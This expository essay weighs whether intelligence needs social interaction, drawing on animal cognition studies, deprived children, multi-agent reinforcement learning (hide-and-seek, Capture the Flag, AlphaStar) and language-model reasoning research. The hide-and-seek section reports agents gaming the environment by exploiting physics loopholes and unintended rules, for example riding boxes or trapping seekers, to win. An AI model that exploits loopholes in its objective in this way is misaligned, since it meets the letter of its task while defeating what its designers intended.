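The odds that a Sumatran would solve a task were almost seven times the odds for a Bornean. If a Bornean had an even chance, a Sumatran would have a chance of about 87%. The estimate is rough because there were so few animals, and the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to about 30. Still, the Borneans were not more likely to succeed on any task, and the three animals that thought of using the rope correctly were all Sumatran.

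Part of the difference may be temperament. The Borneans hit, bit and pushed things more, while the Sumatrans took longer to taste an unfamiliar food (turquoise mashed potato with olives) and opened fewer lids of the wrong color. Forss and colleagues think that patience and self-control helped the Sumatrans focus on the problem, but an ape that attacks a box in frustration may still understand it. The apes' attitude to people could matter too, although no human was near them in the 2016 tests. In *Orientation toward humans predicts cognitive performance in orang-utans*, Damerius, Forss and colleagues (2017) studied a larger sample of 103 captive animals and found that those more drawn to humans were better problem solvers.

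The biggest limitation is that two species provide only one evolutionary comparison. Sumatran forests also produce more fruit than Bornean ones, so a richer diet could have favored the same abilities. One Bornean subspecies has a braincase about 14% smaller than that of Sumatrans, and European zoos don't record which subspecies their animals belong to. Forss and colleagues call their result the first empirical confirmation of the cultural intelligence hypothesis in another species, but it would be fairer to call it consistent with the hypothesis. Bornean orangutans are the less sociable species, yet every one that did the lid task learned which color hid the food.

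### Magpies in large and small groups

Australian magpies defend territories in stable groups of different sizes, which makes it possible to compare larger and smaller groups within one species. In *An intraspecific appraisal of the social intelligence hypothesis*, Ashton, Thornton and Ridley (2018) review their own experiments with 56 wild magpies from 14 groups of 3 to 12 birds in Perth. The birds had to reach food by a detour, learn which color marked the food, learn a new color when the rule changed, and remember where the food was. Birds that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, and birds from larger groups did better overall. None of the tests involved dealing with other birds, so they measured something closer to general intelligence than the lemur experiments did.

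Young magpies from large and small groups did about equally well at first, and those from large groups did better only as they grew up. This suggests that living in a large group trains the birds. But genes can also take effect late. Nobody assigned the magpies to their groups either, so a good territory might support both a large group and healthy chicks.

Smulders (2018), in *Smarter through group living?*, asks whether the factor behind all four tests is cognitive or motivational, because a bird that is keener to get the food could need fewer attempts on every test. Ashton and colleagues found that food intake, fear of new things and time spent on the task did not explain the result, which makes a motivational explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

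Later magpie studies also link group size to cognitive performance but don't explain why. *Social Interactions Are Related to Cognitive Development in Western Australian Magpie Fledglings* (2025) again found that group size predicted scores at 300 days after leaving the nest, but not at 100 or 200. The number of group members whose calls a fledgling responded to and the number that attacked it were both better predictors than group size. Yet in *Aggressive interactions influence cognitive performance in Western Australian magpies* (2024), birds that fought with more group members did worse, while those attacked more often did better. *Extragroup interactions are not related to cognitive performance in a group-living passerine* (2026) found no link between performance and contact with birds outside the group. Because these studies tried so many measures on one population, some of the links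 may be due to chance, and the role of aggression needs confirming in other populations. Also, no magpie in these studies lived alone, so the results suggest that more company may help but can't show that some company is necessary.

Experiments that isolate young animals give inconsistent results. In Ashton and colleagues' review, some studies found that rats raised alone were worse at learning and memory, one found that they were better, and another found a mixture. Tree skinks, a kind of lizard, learned equally well whether they grew up alone or in company. Isolation is very stressful for a social animal, according to the review, and stress by itself can impair learning, so a rat that learns badly after growing up alone may be showing the effects of stress.

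### Octopuses, bears and other loners

The common octopus normally lives alone. It hatches at about the time its mother dies, drifts off in the plankton, and grows up without parents or teachers. In laboratories, octopuses have learned to tell shapes apart, find their way around barriers and get crabs out of closed jars. Some wild octopuses carry coconut shells around to hide in. These abilities suggest that learning and flexible problem solving don't require a social upbringing.

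Octopuses do have some contact with one another. In 1992 Graziano Fiorito and Pietro Scotto reported that octopuses learned which of two colored balls to attack by watching another octopus do it. Even if they are right, the finding gives little support to the claim that social interaction is necessary, because octopuses also learn well by trial and error.

Octopuses are a much weaker counterexample for general intelligence. Researchers have mostly tested them on one kind of problem at a time, so there is little evidence on whether an octopus that is good at one kind is also good at the others, as is true of magpies. No one has shown that an octopus can solve as wide a range of unfamiliar problems as a four-year-old child can.

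A supporter of the cultural intelligence hypothesis can therefore argue that octopuses show a mind can't get very far alone, because each one has to discover everything for itself and what it learns is lost when it dies. This is a reasonable guess, but we can't confirm it by studying octopuses. A common octopus lives for only a year or two, which would limit what it learned even if it had excellent teachers.

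Longer-lived solitary animals are somewhat more informative. In 2016 Sarah Benson-Amram and colleagues gave zoo carnivores of 39 species a latched metal box with food inside. Bears, which mostly live alone, were the most successful family, and species that live in larger groups did no better than others. This is good evidence that animals don't have to be sociable to become good at solving mechanical problems. But bear cubs stay with their mothers for a year or more, and young orangutans stay for many years. No known animal with a long life and a very large brain grows up entirely alone.

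That absence may have little to do with learning. Large brains take a lot of energy to grow, so a young animal with one needs somebody to feed it for a long time. Parents could be necessary for intelligence mainly because they bring food, and comparisons between species would look the same as if parents were necessary because their young learn from them.

### Why nobody can take away only the company

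A clean test of whether children need social interaction to develop general intelligence would raise them with good food, safety, toys and language but no people. This would be cruel, and it is also impossible. A baby can't feed itself or learn its first language by reading, and a machine that fed, comforted and talked to it would be a kind of companion.

Researchers can ethically run only the kind of trial the Bucharest team ran, in which they find children who are already deprived and give some of them better care. The team's policy was also never to keep a child in an institution for the sake of the study. But a good foster home provides affection, conversation, play and a settled routine all at once, so this kind of trial can't show which of them a child's intelligence depends on.

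Children in the orphanages had constant company but little individual attention, and they scored far below average in every area tested. The homesigners had fairly ordinary social and working lives but no shared language. They could work out what another person saw, but they had trouble with false beliefs and exact numbers. Together, these cases suggest that a human child needs attentive care and a shared language much more than many companions. They don't show what a child, or any other learner, could do with the same language and stimulation from something other than a person.

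## Agents that learn by playing one another: hide-and-seek, Capture the Flag and StarCraft

Raising a child in isolation as an experiment would be unethical, but researchers can train an AI agent alone or with others and compare the results. Between about 2017 and 2023, researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI trained many agents in simulated games, partly because they hoped that agents would become more generally capable by playing one another. None of these agents was generally intelligent, but the experiments are still some of the most direct tests of the idea that other agents provide something a solitary learner lacks.

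### The problem problem

Leibo and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to adapt to a diverse set of complex environments. An agent can then become only as clever as its environments require, which is why an agent playing Go as solitaire soon has nothing left to learn. Researchers can raise the limit by building more environments, but doing so by hand is slow, much like designing video games. Leibo and colleagues call this the "problem problem".

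Leibo and colleagues propose letting agents provide one another's problems. Suppose a Go player finds an aggressive opening that beats the opponent's usual replies. The opponent then has to find a new reply, and once it does, the first player has to find something else. Both players end up exploring new strategies because each is trying to beat an opponent who keeps adapting, which Leibo and colleagues call "exploration by exploitation". This offers a way around a standard difficulty in reinforcement learning. An agent that repeats whatever has worked best so far may never find anything better, but an agent that acts at random will almost never stumble on a long sequence of useful actions.

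Leibo and colleagues think evolution solved the problem the same way. Early photosynthesizing organisms filled the air with oxygen, for example, and many later organisms evolved to depend on it. But when they asked, in a manifesto for multi-agent research, whether autocurricula would produce enough variety, they answered "Perhaps not." A series of challenges can repeat itself, and other animals also compete without developing anything like human technology. They suggested that humans escaped the repetition because culture preserved what earlier generations had learned.

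### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) describes OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment. One to three hiders and one to three seekers moved around a simulated physical world with randomly placed walls and rooms, three to nine movable boxes, and two ramps. An agent could move, grab an object, or lock an object in place so that only its own team could unlock it.

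Each game lasted 240 time steps. For the first 96, the seekers could not move and nobody earned a reward. At every later step, each hider received 1 if all the hiders were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. Agents lost 10 for straying too far outside the play area. They earned no reward for using boxes or ramps.

The table shows the strategies that emerged and roughly how many games the agents had played by then.

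| Stage | New strategy | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase and hiders run away | Early in training |
| 2 | Hiders build a shelter from boxes and lock it | 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers push a ramp up to the shelter and jump in | 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them before building | 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers use a locked ramp to climb onto a box, then ride the box to the shelter | 380 million |
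| 6 | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | Later still |

The agents took about 34 hours and 31.7 billion time steps on a large computing system to reach the fourth stage. When Baker and colleagues cut the experience behind each update to a quarter of the usual amount, the agents never reached that stage. The hiders also learned to divide the work, each fetching a different box. During the preparation time, teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a lone hider and teams of three locked 36% more, so the number of locked boxes grew far more slowly than the size of the team.

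The researchers had expected the fourth stage to be the last. The fifth was possible only because the simulation let agents push themselves along even when they were not touching the ground, so an agent that stood on a box and held on to it could move the box too. The sixth stage was a defense against this trick, so two of the six stages depended on a rule that nobody had thought through. Agents also found other loopholes. Some hiders fled the play area behind boxes that they carried as shields, and some agents exploited inaccuracies in the simulated physics.

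In another version of the game, seekers collected food and hiders tried to protect it. Baker and colleagues hoped that the hiders would build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner before the seekers could move, and walled them in with boxes. This solved the stated problem efficiently, and it shows that competition can produce behavior the designers neither asked for nor expected. That possibility also matters for the dispute over motives.

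A single neural network controlled all the hiders and seekers, although each agent acted only on what it could observe itself. When Baker and colleagues gave each agent its own network instead, all six stages still appeared, but the agents needed more practice. Playing against an improving opponent drove the learning, and a copy of the learner served as that opponent at least as well as a separate individual did.

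### What hide-and-seek taught the agents

A lone agent can also be rewarded for exploring. In the simplest method, a program counts how often the agent has been in each situation and rewards it more for rare ones. Baker and colleagues tried this in the hide-and-seek world. When the program counted only the positions of the boxes, a lone agent moved them around a lot and learned to navigate. When it also counted their rotation and speed, the agent moved them much less, probably because a slight nudge was enough to create a "new" situation. A more sophisticated curiosity method did slightly better than counting when both used the agent's full observations, but it had the same weakness. Baker and colleagues concluded that curiosity works well only if a designer first chooses what the agent should be curious about, while competition needs less guidance.

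That is a real advantage, but how far agents and boxes move is a crude measure of useful behavior. To measure ability more directly, the team designed five tests in the same world with the same objects. They compared agents trained in hide-and-seek with agents trained by curiosity and agents starting from scratch. All three practiced the new tasks, except in the counting test, where the network stayed fixed and only a small add-on learned to read out the answer.

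| Test | What the agent had to do | How hide-and-seek agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes go left or right behind a wall and report how many went each way | Slightly worse than curious agents |
| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the starting point | Slightly better than both others |
| Sequential lock | Discover the right order for locking four boxes | Slightly better than both others |
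| Construction from blueprint | Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both others |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as agents starting from scratch, but slightly slower to learn |

The hide-and-seek agents had built shelters in hundreds of millions of games, but this gave them no advantage when they had to build one around a cylinder. Baker and colleagues think the agents' skills were too closely tied to the original game to reuse easily.

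The team also tested agents from each of the six stages. Agents from the last stage did 20% better on lock and return than agents from the first, so their memory had probably improved. First-stage agents did best at object counting, and the ability then declined. On the two construction tests, agents that had not yet learned to use any tools did about as well as the rest. The agents' general ability therefore did not improve steadily, even though their strategies looked increasingly clever to a human observer.

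### Copying the better models

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced population-based training (PBT) as a way to choose the settings that control how a model learns. One version works like this:

1. Train: each model in a population of, say, 40 learns separately for a while, with its own settings.
2. Evaluate: the algorithm ranks the models by their recent scores.
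3. Copy: each model in the bottom 20% becomes a copy of one chosen at random from the top 20%, including its settings.
4. Perturb: the algorithm multiplies each copied setting by either 1.2 or 0.8, and training continues.

A small example in the paper shows why copying helps. Two models each try to maximize 1.2 − (*x*² + *y*²), and both start with *x* and *y* at 0.9. The maximum is 1.2, when both numbers are zero. But one model's settings let it change only *x* and the other's only *y*, so each gets stuck at a score of about 0.4. The researchers then let the weaker model copy the better one's numbers after every four steps and slightly change its direction. This combines progress on *x* and *y*, and the models reach the maximum.

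On a set of 15 three-dimensional tasks, the best agent trained with PBT averaged 106% of human performance, compared with 93% when the same number of agents trained with fixed settings chosen at random. PBT also improved models that translated English into German. Those models did not interact with one another, so PBT's success alone is not evidence that intelligence needs interaction.

The method also tends to be shortsighted, because it compares models during training, when the leading model may not be the one that will end up best. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) gives the example of the learning rate, which controls how large a correction a model makes. Engineers often keep it high for a long time because this gives better results later. PBT favors settings that raise scores soon, so its models can end up worse than models trained on a good hand-written schedule.

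### Capture the Flag

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, combined PBT with agents that did interact. They trained 30 agents to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III. Two teams of two tried to carry each other's flag back to their own base, and players could tag opponents to send them back to their starting points. The agents saw only the pixels on their own screens and could not talk. Each played about 450,000 five-minute games on randomly generated maps, or more than four years of continuous play. The program matched agents of similar skill so that the result was usually uncertain.

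It is hard to tell from a single win or loss at the end of a game which of the 4,500 actions before it were good, and agents that received no other reward learned nothing. The researchers therefore gave each agent internal rewards for 13 kinds of event, such as picking up the flag, tagging an opponent, or letting the other team score. They decided in advance which events were good and which were bad, but drew the initial size of each reward at random, between 0.1 and 10.

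Learning then took place at two levels. Within its games, each agent learned to collect as much of its own internal reward as possible. Across the population, PBT compared agents by how likely they were to win. An agent that looked much weaker than another copied its network, settings and internal rewards. Each copied number then had a 5% chance of going up or down by 20%, and the agent played at least 1,000 games before it could change again. Evolution made sugar taste sweet in a similar way, since animals seek the taste and those with useful tastes have more offspring. Selection for winning changed what the agents pursued. Early in training, they got a large reward for picking up the flag. Later that reward shrank, while the reward for tagging opponents and the penalty for letting them score doubled.

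The trained agents beat strong human players. On maps that neither side had seen, teams of two people captured an average of 16 fewer flags per game than teams of two agents. The agents' faster reactions and better aim explain part of the gap, but they still won more often than people when the researchers reduced their accuracy to a human level. Two professional game testers then looked for weaknesses. On one fixed map, the testers were winning consistently after six hours, because they had mapped the agents' usual routes and talked to each other about how to avoid them. The agents were no longer learning during these matches, so they couldn't adapt to this plan. On maps that changed every game, the testers won only 25% of the time. They had practiced for hours, though, while the agents had trained for years.

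Jaderberg and colleagues also gave several versions of their agent a test without opponents, in which two teammates simply fetched flags. This makes it possible to see roughly what each part of the method added:

| Version | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| Self-play, with the game's standard points as rewards | 9 |
| The same agent trained in a population with PBT | 14 |
| The same, with evolved internal rewards | 23 |
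| The same, with an improved network and memory | 37 |
| The last version, trained only on fetching flags | 44 |

Moving from self-play to a population helped, although it is unclear how much of the gain came from meeting varied players and how much from PBT's copying. The largest gain came from improving the network, which could help a solitary agent just as much. The agent with 37 flags had never practiced this version of the game, so it had learned something from competition that it could use elsewhere. But an agent that had trained without opponents did even better. Practicing against opponents was therefore useful, but not necessary, for learning to find a way through an unfamiliar maze with a teammate.

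### When self-play goes in circles

In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that has learned to play rock loses to a copy that learns paper. The next copy learns scissors, and the one after that goes back to rock. Each version beats the one before it, so a record of wins would look like steady progress, even though the agent returns to its original strategy after three rounds.

One remedy, called fictitious self-play, trains each new version against a mixture of all the earlier ones. In rock-paper-scissors, this mixture approaches one-third of each choice over time, and no opponent can exploit a player who chooses at random in those proportions.

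An agent that gives up a strategy may be improving rather than cycling through old strategies. Leibo and colleagues mention AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned Go without human games. It rediscovered several standard sequences of moves that human experts use, then dropped some of them for new variations. To tell progress from cycling, researchers have to check whether the latest version still beats the old ones.

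StarCraft II, a war game in which players build armies and direct them in real time, is much more complicated but has a similar structure. Each type of unit is strong against some types and weak against others. A player also sees only part of the map, chooses among about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, and makes thousands of choices per game. While developing *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind found that even fictitious self-play did not produce strong players. An agent tended to concentrate on whichever strategy was easiest to improve and abandon others that would have worked with more practice.

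Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe DeepMind's solution, a league of twelve agents with different jobs:

- Three main agents, one for each of the game's three "races", tried to beat everyone and most often played the opponents that gave them trouble.
- Three main exploiters played only against the current main agents and looked for weaknesses in them.
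- Six league exploiters looked for weaknesses that the whole league shared.

An exploiter repeatedly practices one attack against the main agents so that they learn to stop it. It doesn't need to be a good all-round player. The program regularly reset the exploiters so that they would find new attacks, and saved copies of the agents as opponents. Over 44 days the league accumulated almost 900 players. A main agent that forgot how to beat an old strategy would soon meet it again, so the archive did for AlphaStar roughly what Leibo and colleagues think cultural memory did for humans.

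The final agents ranked above 99.8% of the people on the game's official server. In smaller experiments on a single map, Vinyals and colleagues measured how much each part of the method contributed, using Elo, the rating system used in chess. A league of main agents alone produced a player rated 1540. Adding main exploiters raised the rating to 1693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1824. A player with that total gain of 284 points would win about 84% of games against the version trained without exploiters. Plain self-play produced a player rated 1519, almost as high as the league of main agents alone, but that player was more likely to lose to its own earlier versions.

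Learning from human games mattered far more than exploiters. Before the league began, the agents learned to imitate recorded games between people, which put them above 84% of human players. During league training, they were penalized for straying too far from that style. In the smaller experiments, an agent that used no human data reached a rating of only 149, while the game's built-in "very easy" opponent rated 418. Imitation alone reached 936. These experiments were much shorter than the full training, so an agent without human data might have improved eventually. The league was very good at refining strategies people had already discovered, but DeepMind thought even a strong league had almost no chance of finding good strategies in so large a game without some prior knowledge.

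AlphaStar may also have been easier to beat than its rank suggests. It played under anonymous accounts, so its opponents, unlike the testers in Capture the Flag, could not study it over many games. Grzegorz Komincz, a professional player, said some of its weaknesses were still visible.

### Learning to follow a demonstrator

Agents can also learn from others who are not their rivals. In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) at DeepMind trained agents that learned by watching someone who already knew what to do. An agent moved through a simulated landscape containing several colored spheres. It earned a point for each sphere it entered in the correct order and lost a point for entering a wrong one. The order changed with every episode, and nothing in the landscape revealed it. With *n* spheres, the chance of guessing a correct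 order is 2/(*n* − 1)!, which is one in three for four spheres and one in twelve for five.

The demonstrator was a simple scripted bot that knew the order. It came and went unpredictably during training, so an agent that only followed it would be lost whenever it disappeared. To measure how much the agent learned from the bot, the researchers compared three of the agent's scores: with the bot present throughout (*F*), with the bot present for the first half (*H*), and alone (*S*). If *E* is the bot's own score, the measure is

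transmission = ½(*F* − *S*)/*E* + ½(*H* − *S*)/*E*

An agent that follows the bot perfectly but remembers nothing scores *E* when the bot stays, half of *E* when the bot leaves halfway, and 0 when it is alone. Its transmission is ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75. If it also remembered the route perfectly, its transmission would be 1. An agent that does equally well with or without the bot has a transmission of 0.

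In a small world with four spheres, training went through four phases. The agent first learned to move around, then to follow the bot, which raised transmission to 0.75. Next it began to remember the route after the bot had gone, and transmission approached 1. Finally, transmission fell back toward 0 while the agent's score kept rising, because it had learned to find the order by itself by trying spheres and remembering the results. It overtook the bot, which wasted time by going through the center of each sphere when touching the edge was enough.

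Bhoopchand and colleagues then removed the ingredients one at a time, using five spheres:

- Without the bot, the agent learned to avoid the spheres altogether, since wrong guesses cost points.
- Without memory, it scored nothing.
- It also scored nothing without an extra training exercise, predicting where the other player was, that made it pay attention to the bot.
- If the bot never left, the agent learned to follow but not to remember.

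In larger worlds with hills and obstacles, the program also had to make the worlds harder gradually, as the agent improved. Agents that trained on the hardest worlds from the start, or on a random mixture of easy and hard ones, did much worse.

This is a small, clear example of developmental necessity, at least for one learning method. The agent needed a demonstrator to learn how to work out the order, and could then do so alone. But the researchers attribute the lone agent's failure to its unstructured exploration, and an agent that explored better might have succeeded without help. The bot also never reacted to the agent, so it taught only by demonstration.

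When the bot demonstrated a wrong order, the agents followed it and kept repeating it after the bot had left, even though they were losing points. They had trained only with reliable demonstrators, so they had no reason to learn when to stop copying one. The agents could also learn from a human player, but the only person who tested this was a member of the research team. The task was narrow, and the researchers could not tell whether the agents had remembered the order of the spheres or just a path through the landscape.

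### Opponents or varied tasks?

All of these agents became good at their games, but none of the experiments showed that other agents were the main reason, or that the skills would keep growing. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues favor multi-agent training but acknowledge its limits. Hide-and-seek, Capture the Flag and StarCraft are all zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Average players can use many styles, because most styles work against some opponents. As players improve, weak styles disappear, and in two-player games the best players are left with a few strategies that beat one another in a cycle. Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues compared this pattern to a spinning top, which is wide in the middle and narrow at the tip. Agents therefore face fewer new problems from their opponents as they become experts.

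The rules of the game also limit what agents can learn. Baker and colleagues wrote that agents playing hide-and-seek would probably never go beyond the six strategies they had found unless somebody extended the environment. AlphaStar could not use what it had learned about StarCraft to play hide-and-seek, plan a journey or read a letter. A designer still has to supply each new environment, so competition between agents only partly solved the problem problem.

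Varied tasks could also explain what the agents did learn. A program can generate new tasks without any opponents, and most of these experiments combined such tasks with competition. Baker and colleagues tested less varied versions of hide-and-seek. With random walls and rooms, all six strategies emerged even when one hider faced one seeker with a fixed set of seven boxes. Without walls, the same game produced only two strategies, or four when the teams and boxes varied. Every version had opponents who kept adapting, so competition alone can't explain why some versions produced more strategies than others.

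In 2019 Rui Wang and colleagues published POET, a program that trains simulated walkers without opponents. It generates obstacle courses, keeps changing them, and discards any that are too easy or too hard for the current walkers. The walkers never meet, although the program sometimes copies a walker from one course to another. Varied tasks of suitable difficulty seem to provide much of what Leibo and colleagues hoped to get from other agents.

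The claim that intelligence needs other minds loses most of its meaning if anything that adapts to a learner counts as social interaction. A supporter of multi-agent training could call a program that invents obstacle courses a kind of opponent, and Leibo and colleagues do apply the term "adaptive unit" to species and whole societies as well as agents. But a textbook app that chooses harder exercises for a good student would then count too. A better argument for multi-agent training is that opponents can find weaknesses a task designer would never think of, such as a shelter's vulnerability to a seeker riding on a box. To measure how much this helps, researchers would have to give one agent adapting opponents and another an equally rich supply of generated tasks, with the same computing power, and test both on unfamiliar problems. Baker and colleagues compared competition only with curiosity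 and with no prior training.

Researchers continued this work after 2019, often on the same games. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an attempt to rebuild AlphaStar's league on a much smaller budget. Its system generated training games at 1/73 of DeepMind's speed, so the team used only one main agent and four exploiters. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* later gave the exploiters specific goals, which made them better at spotting weaknesses, and trained agents to model their opponents. These were improvements in playing StarCraft, and by 2024 Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues had concluded that multi-agent algorithms "still fail at compounding innovation", the process in which each discovery makes further ones possible. They hoped that combining competition with cooperation, social learning and language would do better.

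By then, the most general AI systems were language models, which learn first from text that people have written rather than from playing one another. Developers have since used self-play to train some of them further. AlphaStar had followed the same order on a smaller scale, learning from a large record of human games before it played against other agents.

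## Language models trained on human text

Training on human text gives a language model a head start at almost everything people write about, much as records of human games gave AlphaStar a head start at one game. Developers first train the model on an enormous collection of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Then they use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes out a solution to a problem, a program marks the final answer right or wrong, and the training algorithm makes the kinds of writing that led to right answers more likely. Developers call a model trained to work through problems this way a reasoning model, and the text it writes before its answer a reasoning trace. Neither stage requires another agent that learns, competes or responds to the model.

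By late 2026, general-purpose models had a very wide range of abilities. In October, Agence France-Presse reported that an engineer had used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. In November, OpenAI showed that its GPT-6 models, with some help from specialized biology models, could design new proteins that bound to their targets in laboratory tests. That month OpenAI also released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, meaning that multiplying two very large *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers takes about *n* to the power 2.25 steps and no fewer. Decades of work had lowered the best known upper bound on the exponent to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2, as Andreas Maier (2026) explained in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

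If reading and then practicing on problems with checkable answers can produce this, capable AI probably doesn't need to be trained in a society of agents. But the companies don't publish their full training methods, so some of these systems may also have practiced with other models. Companies can also run many copies of a model on one hard problem, which may help solve it even if the model learned its skills without other agents.

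### Text as a product of social life

The text came from people who talked, taught and corrected one another, so a model that learns from it is not entirely solitary. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues compare such models to writing, libraries and markets, and argue that we should not think of them as intelligent agents at all. A language model condenses a huge body of writing into something a user can query, much as a market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is getting help from thousands of earlier applicants, and from the workers who rated the model's answers during training. Farrell and Cosma Shalizi repeated the argument in *AI as Social Technology* (2026).

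Farrell and colleagues are right about where the models' knowledge came from, but their view of what the models can do has held up less well. They expected the models to be least accurate in situations that were rare in their data or entirely new, and wrote that making them bigger would not turn them into intelligent agents. But finding the exponent of matrix multiplication takes more than storing what people have written, as a library does. We also don't usually think of an educated person as a kind of library, though she too depends on what others wrote.

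Human raters provide better evidence of a need for interaction than human text does, because they respond to what the model does. They matter most for tasks where no program can tell a good answer from a bad one, such as writing a letter of condolence, and less for arithmetic, which a simple program can check.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, draw the bolder conclusion that the way to more powerful AI is to build richer societies of people and AI agents, not one colossal mind. They describe every parameter of a language model (the numbers that training adjusts) as a compressed residue of human communication. In their history, each great advance in intelligence came from a new kind of social unit, starting with primate groups and continuing through language, writing and bureaucracy. The evidence for the primate step is mixed. Their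 example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounts did for the economy.

The scribe is a good example of how a system can do more than any of its members understands. But the scribe could still add up the grain alone, as Henrich's arrow maker could make arrows. Nor does the fact that a model's training material came from a society mean that the next improvement must come from one, just as a child who learned to read from her parents may later do her best work alone.

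### Small brains and short lives

In 2019, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah commented on the simulation by Muthukrishna and colleagues in which large brains evolved together with learning from others. Shah doubted that the story of human evolution applies to AI. In Shah's view, social learning was worthwhile in that simulation because the drawbacks of a bigger brain grow disproportionately with its size and because its owner eventually dies. Neither limit applies to AI in the same way.

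A version of Shah's example with small numbers shows why it matters how resource use grows with brain size. Suppose there are ten things to discover, each discovery takes one unit of brain, and the resources a brain needs equal the square of its size. One brain that discovers everything needs 10² = 100 units of resources. Ten brains that discover one thing each need 10 in total. If each also gets a second unit of brain for learning from the others, the total is 10 × 2² = 40, still much less than the single large brain needs. Now suppose that resource use rises in proportion to size, as Shah thought it roughly does for AI. The single large model needs 10, and ten small ones that also learn from one another need 20. Social learning therefore saves resources under the first rule but wastes them under the second.

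The example is generous to social learning because it assumes that one unit of brain is enough to absorb everything the others found. In the simulation, knowledge takes up room whether an individual discovers it or learns it from others. The example may also be too generous to the single large model, because developers usually train larger models on proportionally more text, so doubling a model's size roughly quadruples the computation.

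The point about death is stronger. Pope (2023) similarly argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the animals of one generation perform billions of steps of learning during their lives, then lose all of it when they die. Human culture preserves part of what people learn, while a saved copy of a program preserves everything. Muthukrishna, who helped develop the cultural explanation of large brains, wrote in a letter to the journal *Inference* that the same theory allows a second path to large brains, through individual learning, which might explain octopuses and their relatives. Nobody had tested that prediction at the time.

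Shah expected that AI would in practice need social learning to use what humans already know. But he argued that learning from humans would take AI only to about the human level, after which it would have to discover things on its own. Developers now train language models in roughly this way, first on people's writing and then through practice. It is still disputed whether that practice works better with other agents.

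### Reasoning that reads like a conversation

Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that a reasoning model solves problems by simulating a group of people who disagree. They gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four models trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length. Two of the four, DeepSeek-V3 and a version of Qwen-2.5, came from the same base models as the reasoning models.

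Gemini 2.5 Pro, another AI model, then read the traces and counted instances of four "conversational" behaviors: asking and answering a question, shifting to another perspective, setting perspectives against each other, and reconciling them. On the same problems, and after adjusting for trace length, DeepSeek-R1 was 35 percentage points more likely than DeepSeek-V3 to ask and answer questions repeatedly and 21 points more likely to shift perspective repeatedly. For QwQ-32B and its relative, the differences were 46 and 38 points. In one chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1 interrupted its reasoning to note that a molecule was cyclohexadiene, not benzene, while DeepSeek-V3 continued without interruption and reached a wrong answer. These behaviors were more common on harder problems.

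To test whether the behaviors helped, Kim and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to a particular kind of text. From 32,768 features, they picked one that responds to words like "Oh!" when speakers take turns. They strengthened it in an 8-billion-parameter model while the model played Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, for example, (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 is a solution. Accuracy on 1,024 problems rose from 27.1% to 54.8%.

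They also trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on Countdown with a reward that depended 90% on a correct answer and 10% on the right format. Accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%. The reward did not depend on dialogue, but the model's reasoning contained more self-directed questions and more conflict between perspectives as training went on. Shifts of perspective increased at first, then declined once the model could find answers with fewer of them.

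In a last experiment, some copies of this model first studied 500 dialogues in which characters solved Countdown problems together, and others studied monologues that solved the same problems. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, the copies trained on dialogue solved about 38% of problems and those trained on monologue solved 28%. An independent review, *A closer look at the societies of thought paper*, reports that a copy with no such preparation solved 6%. But the two prepared versions ended up almost equally accurate, and the unprepared one eventually caught up. The advantage of dialogue lasted longer in a different small model, Llama-3.2-3B, which after 150 steps solved 40% of problems if it had studied dialogue and 18% if it had studied monologue.

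### Conversation or self-checking?

Kim and colleagues found that language models reason better when they question their own work, but the evidence that this is a social process is much weaker.

An AI judge assigned the labels. Its labels for the four behaviors matched a human rater's fairly well, so it was probably counting something real. Kim and colleagues also had the judge divide each trace into separate voices and fill in a personality questionnaire for each one. They tested this on transcripts of 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed, and the judge identified the number of speakers well. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the test can't show whether the judge would find several voices in the writing of one person who kept changing her mind.

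The definitions also don't clearly separate conversation from checking one's own work. "Wait, that can't be right" counts as a conflict of perspectives, and trying a calculation and reporting the result can count as a question and an answer, although a student doing homework alone does both. Kim and colleagues also weakened the feature in the steering experiment, so we can see which behaviors changed along with accuracy. The table shows the change from the unsteered model, with behaviors counted per trace.

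| | Feature weakened | Feature strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −3.3 percentage points | +27.7 percentage points |
| Questions asked and answered | −0.8 | +2.2 |
| Shifts of perspective | −1.0 | +1.2 |
| Conflicts of perspective | −1.3 | +1.1 |
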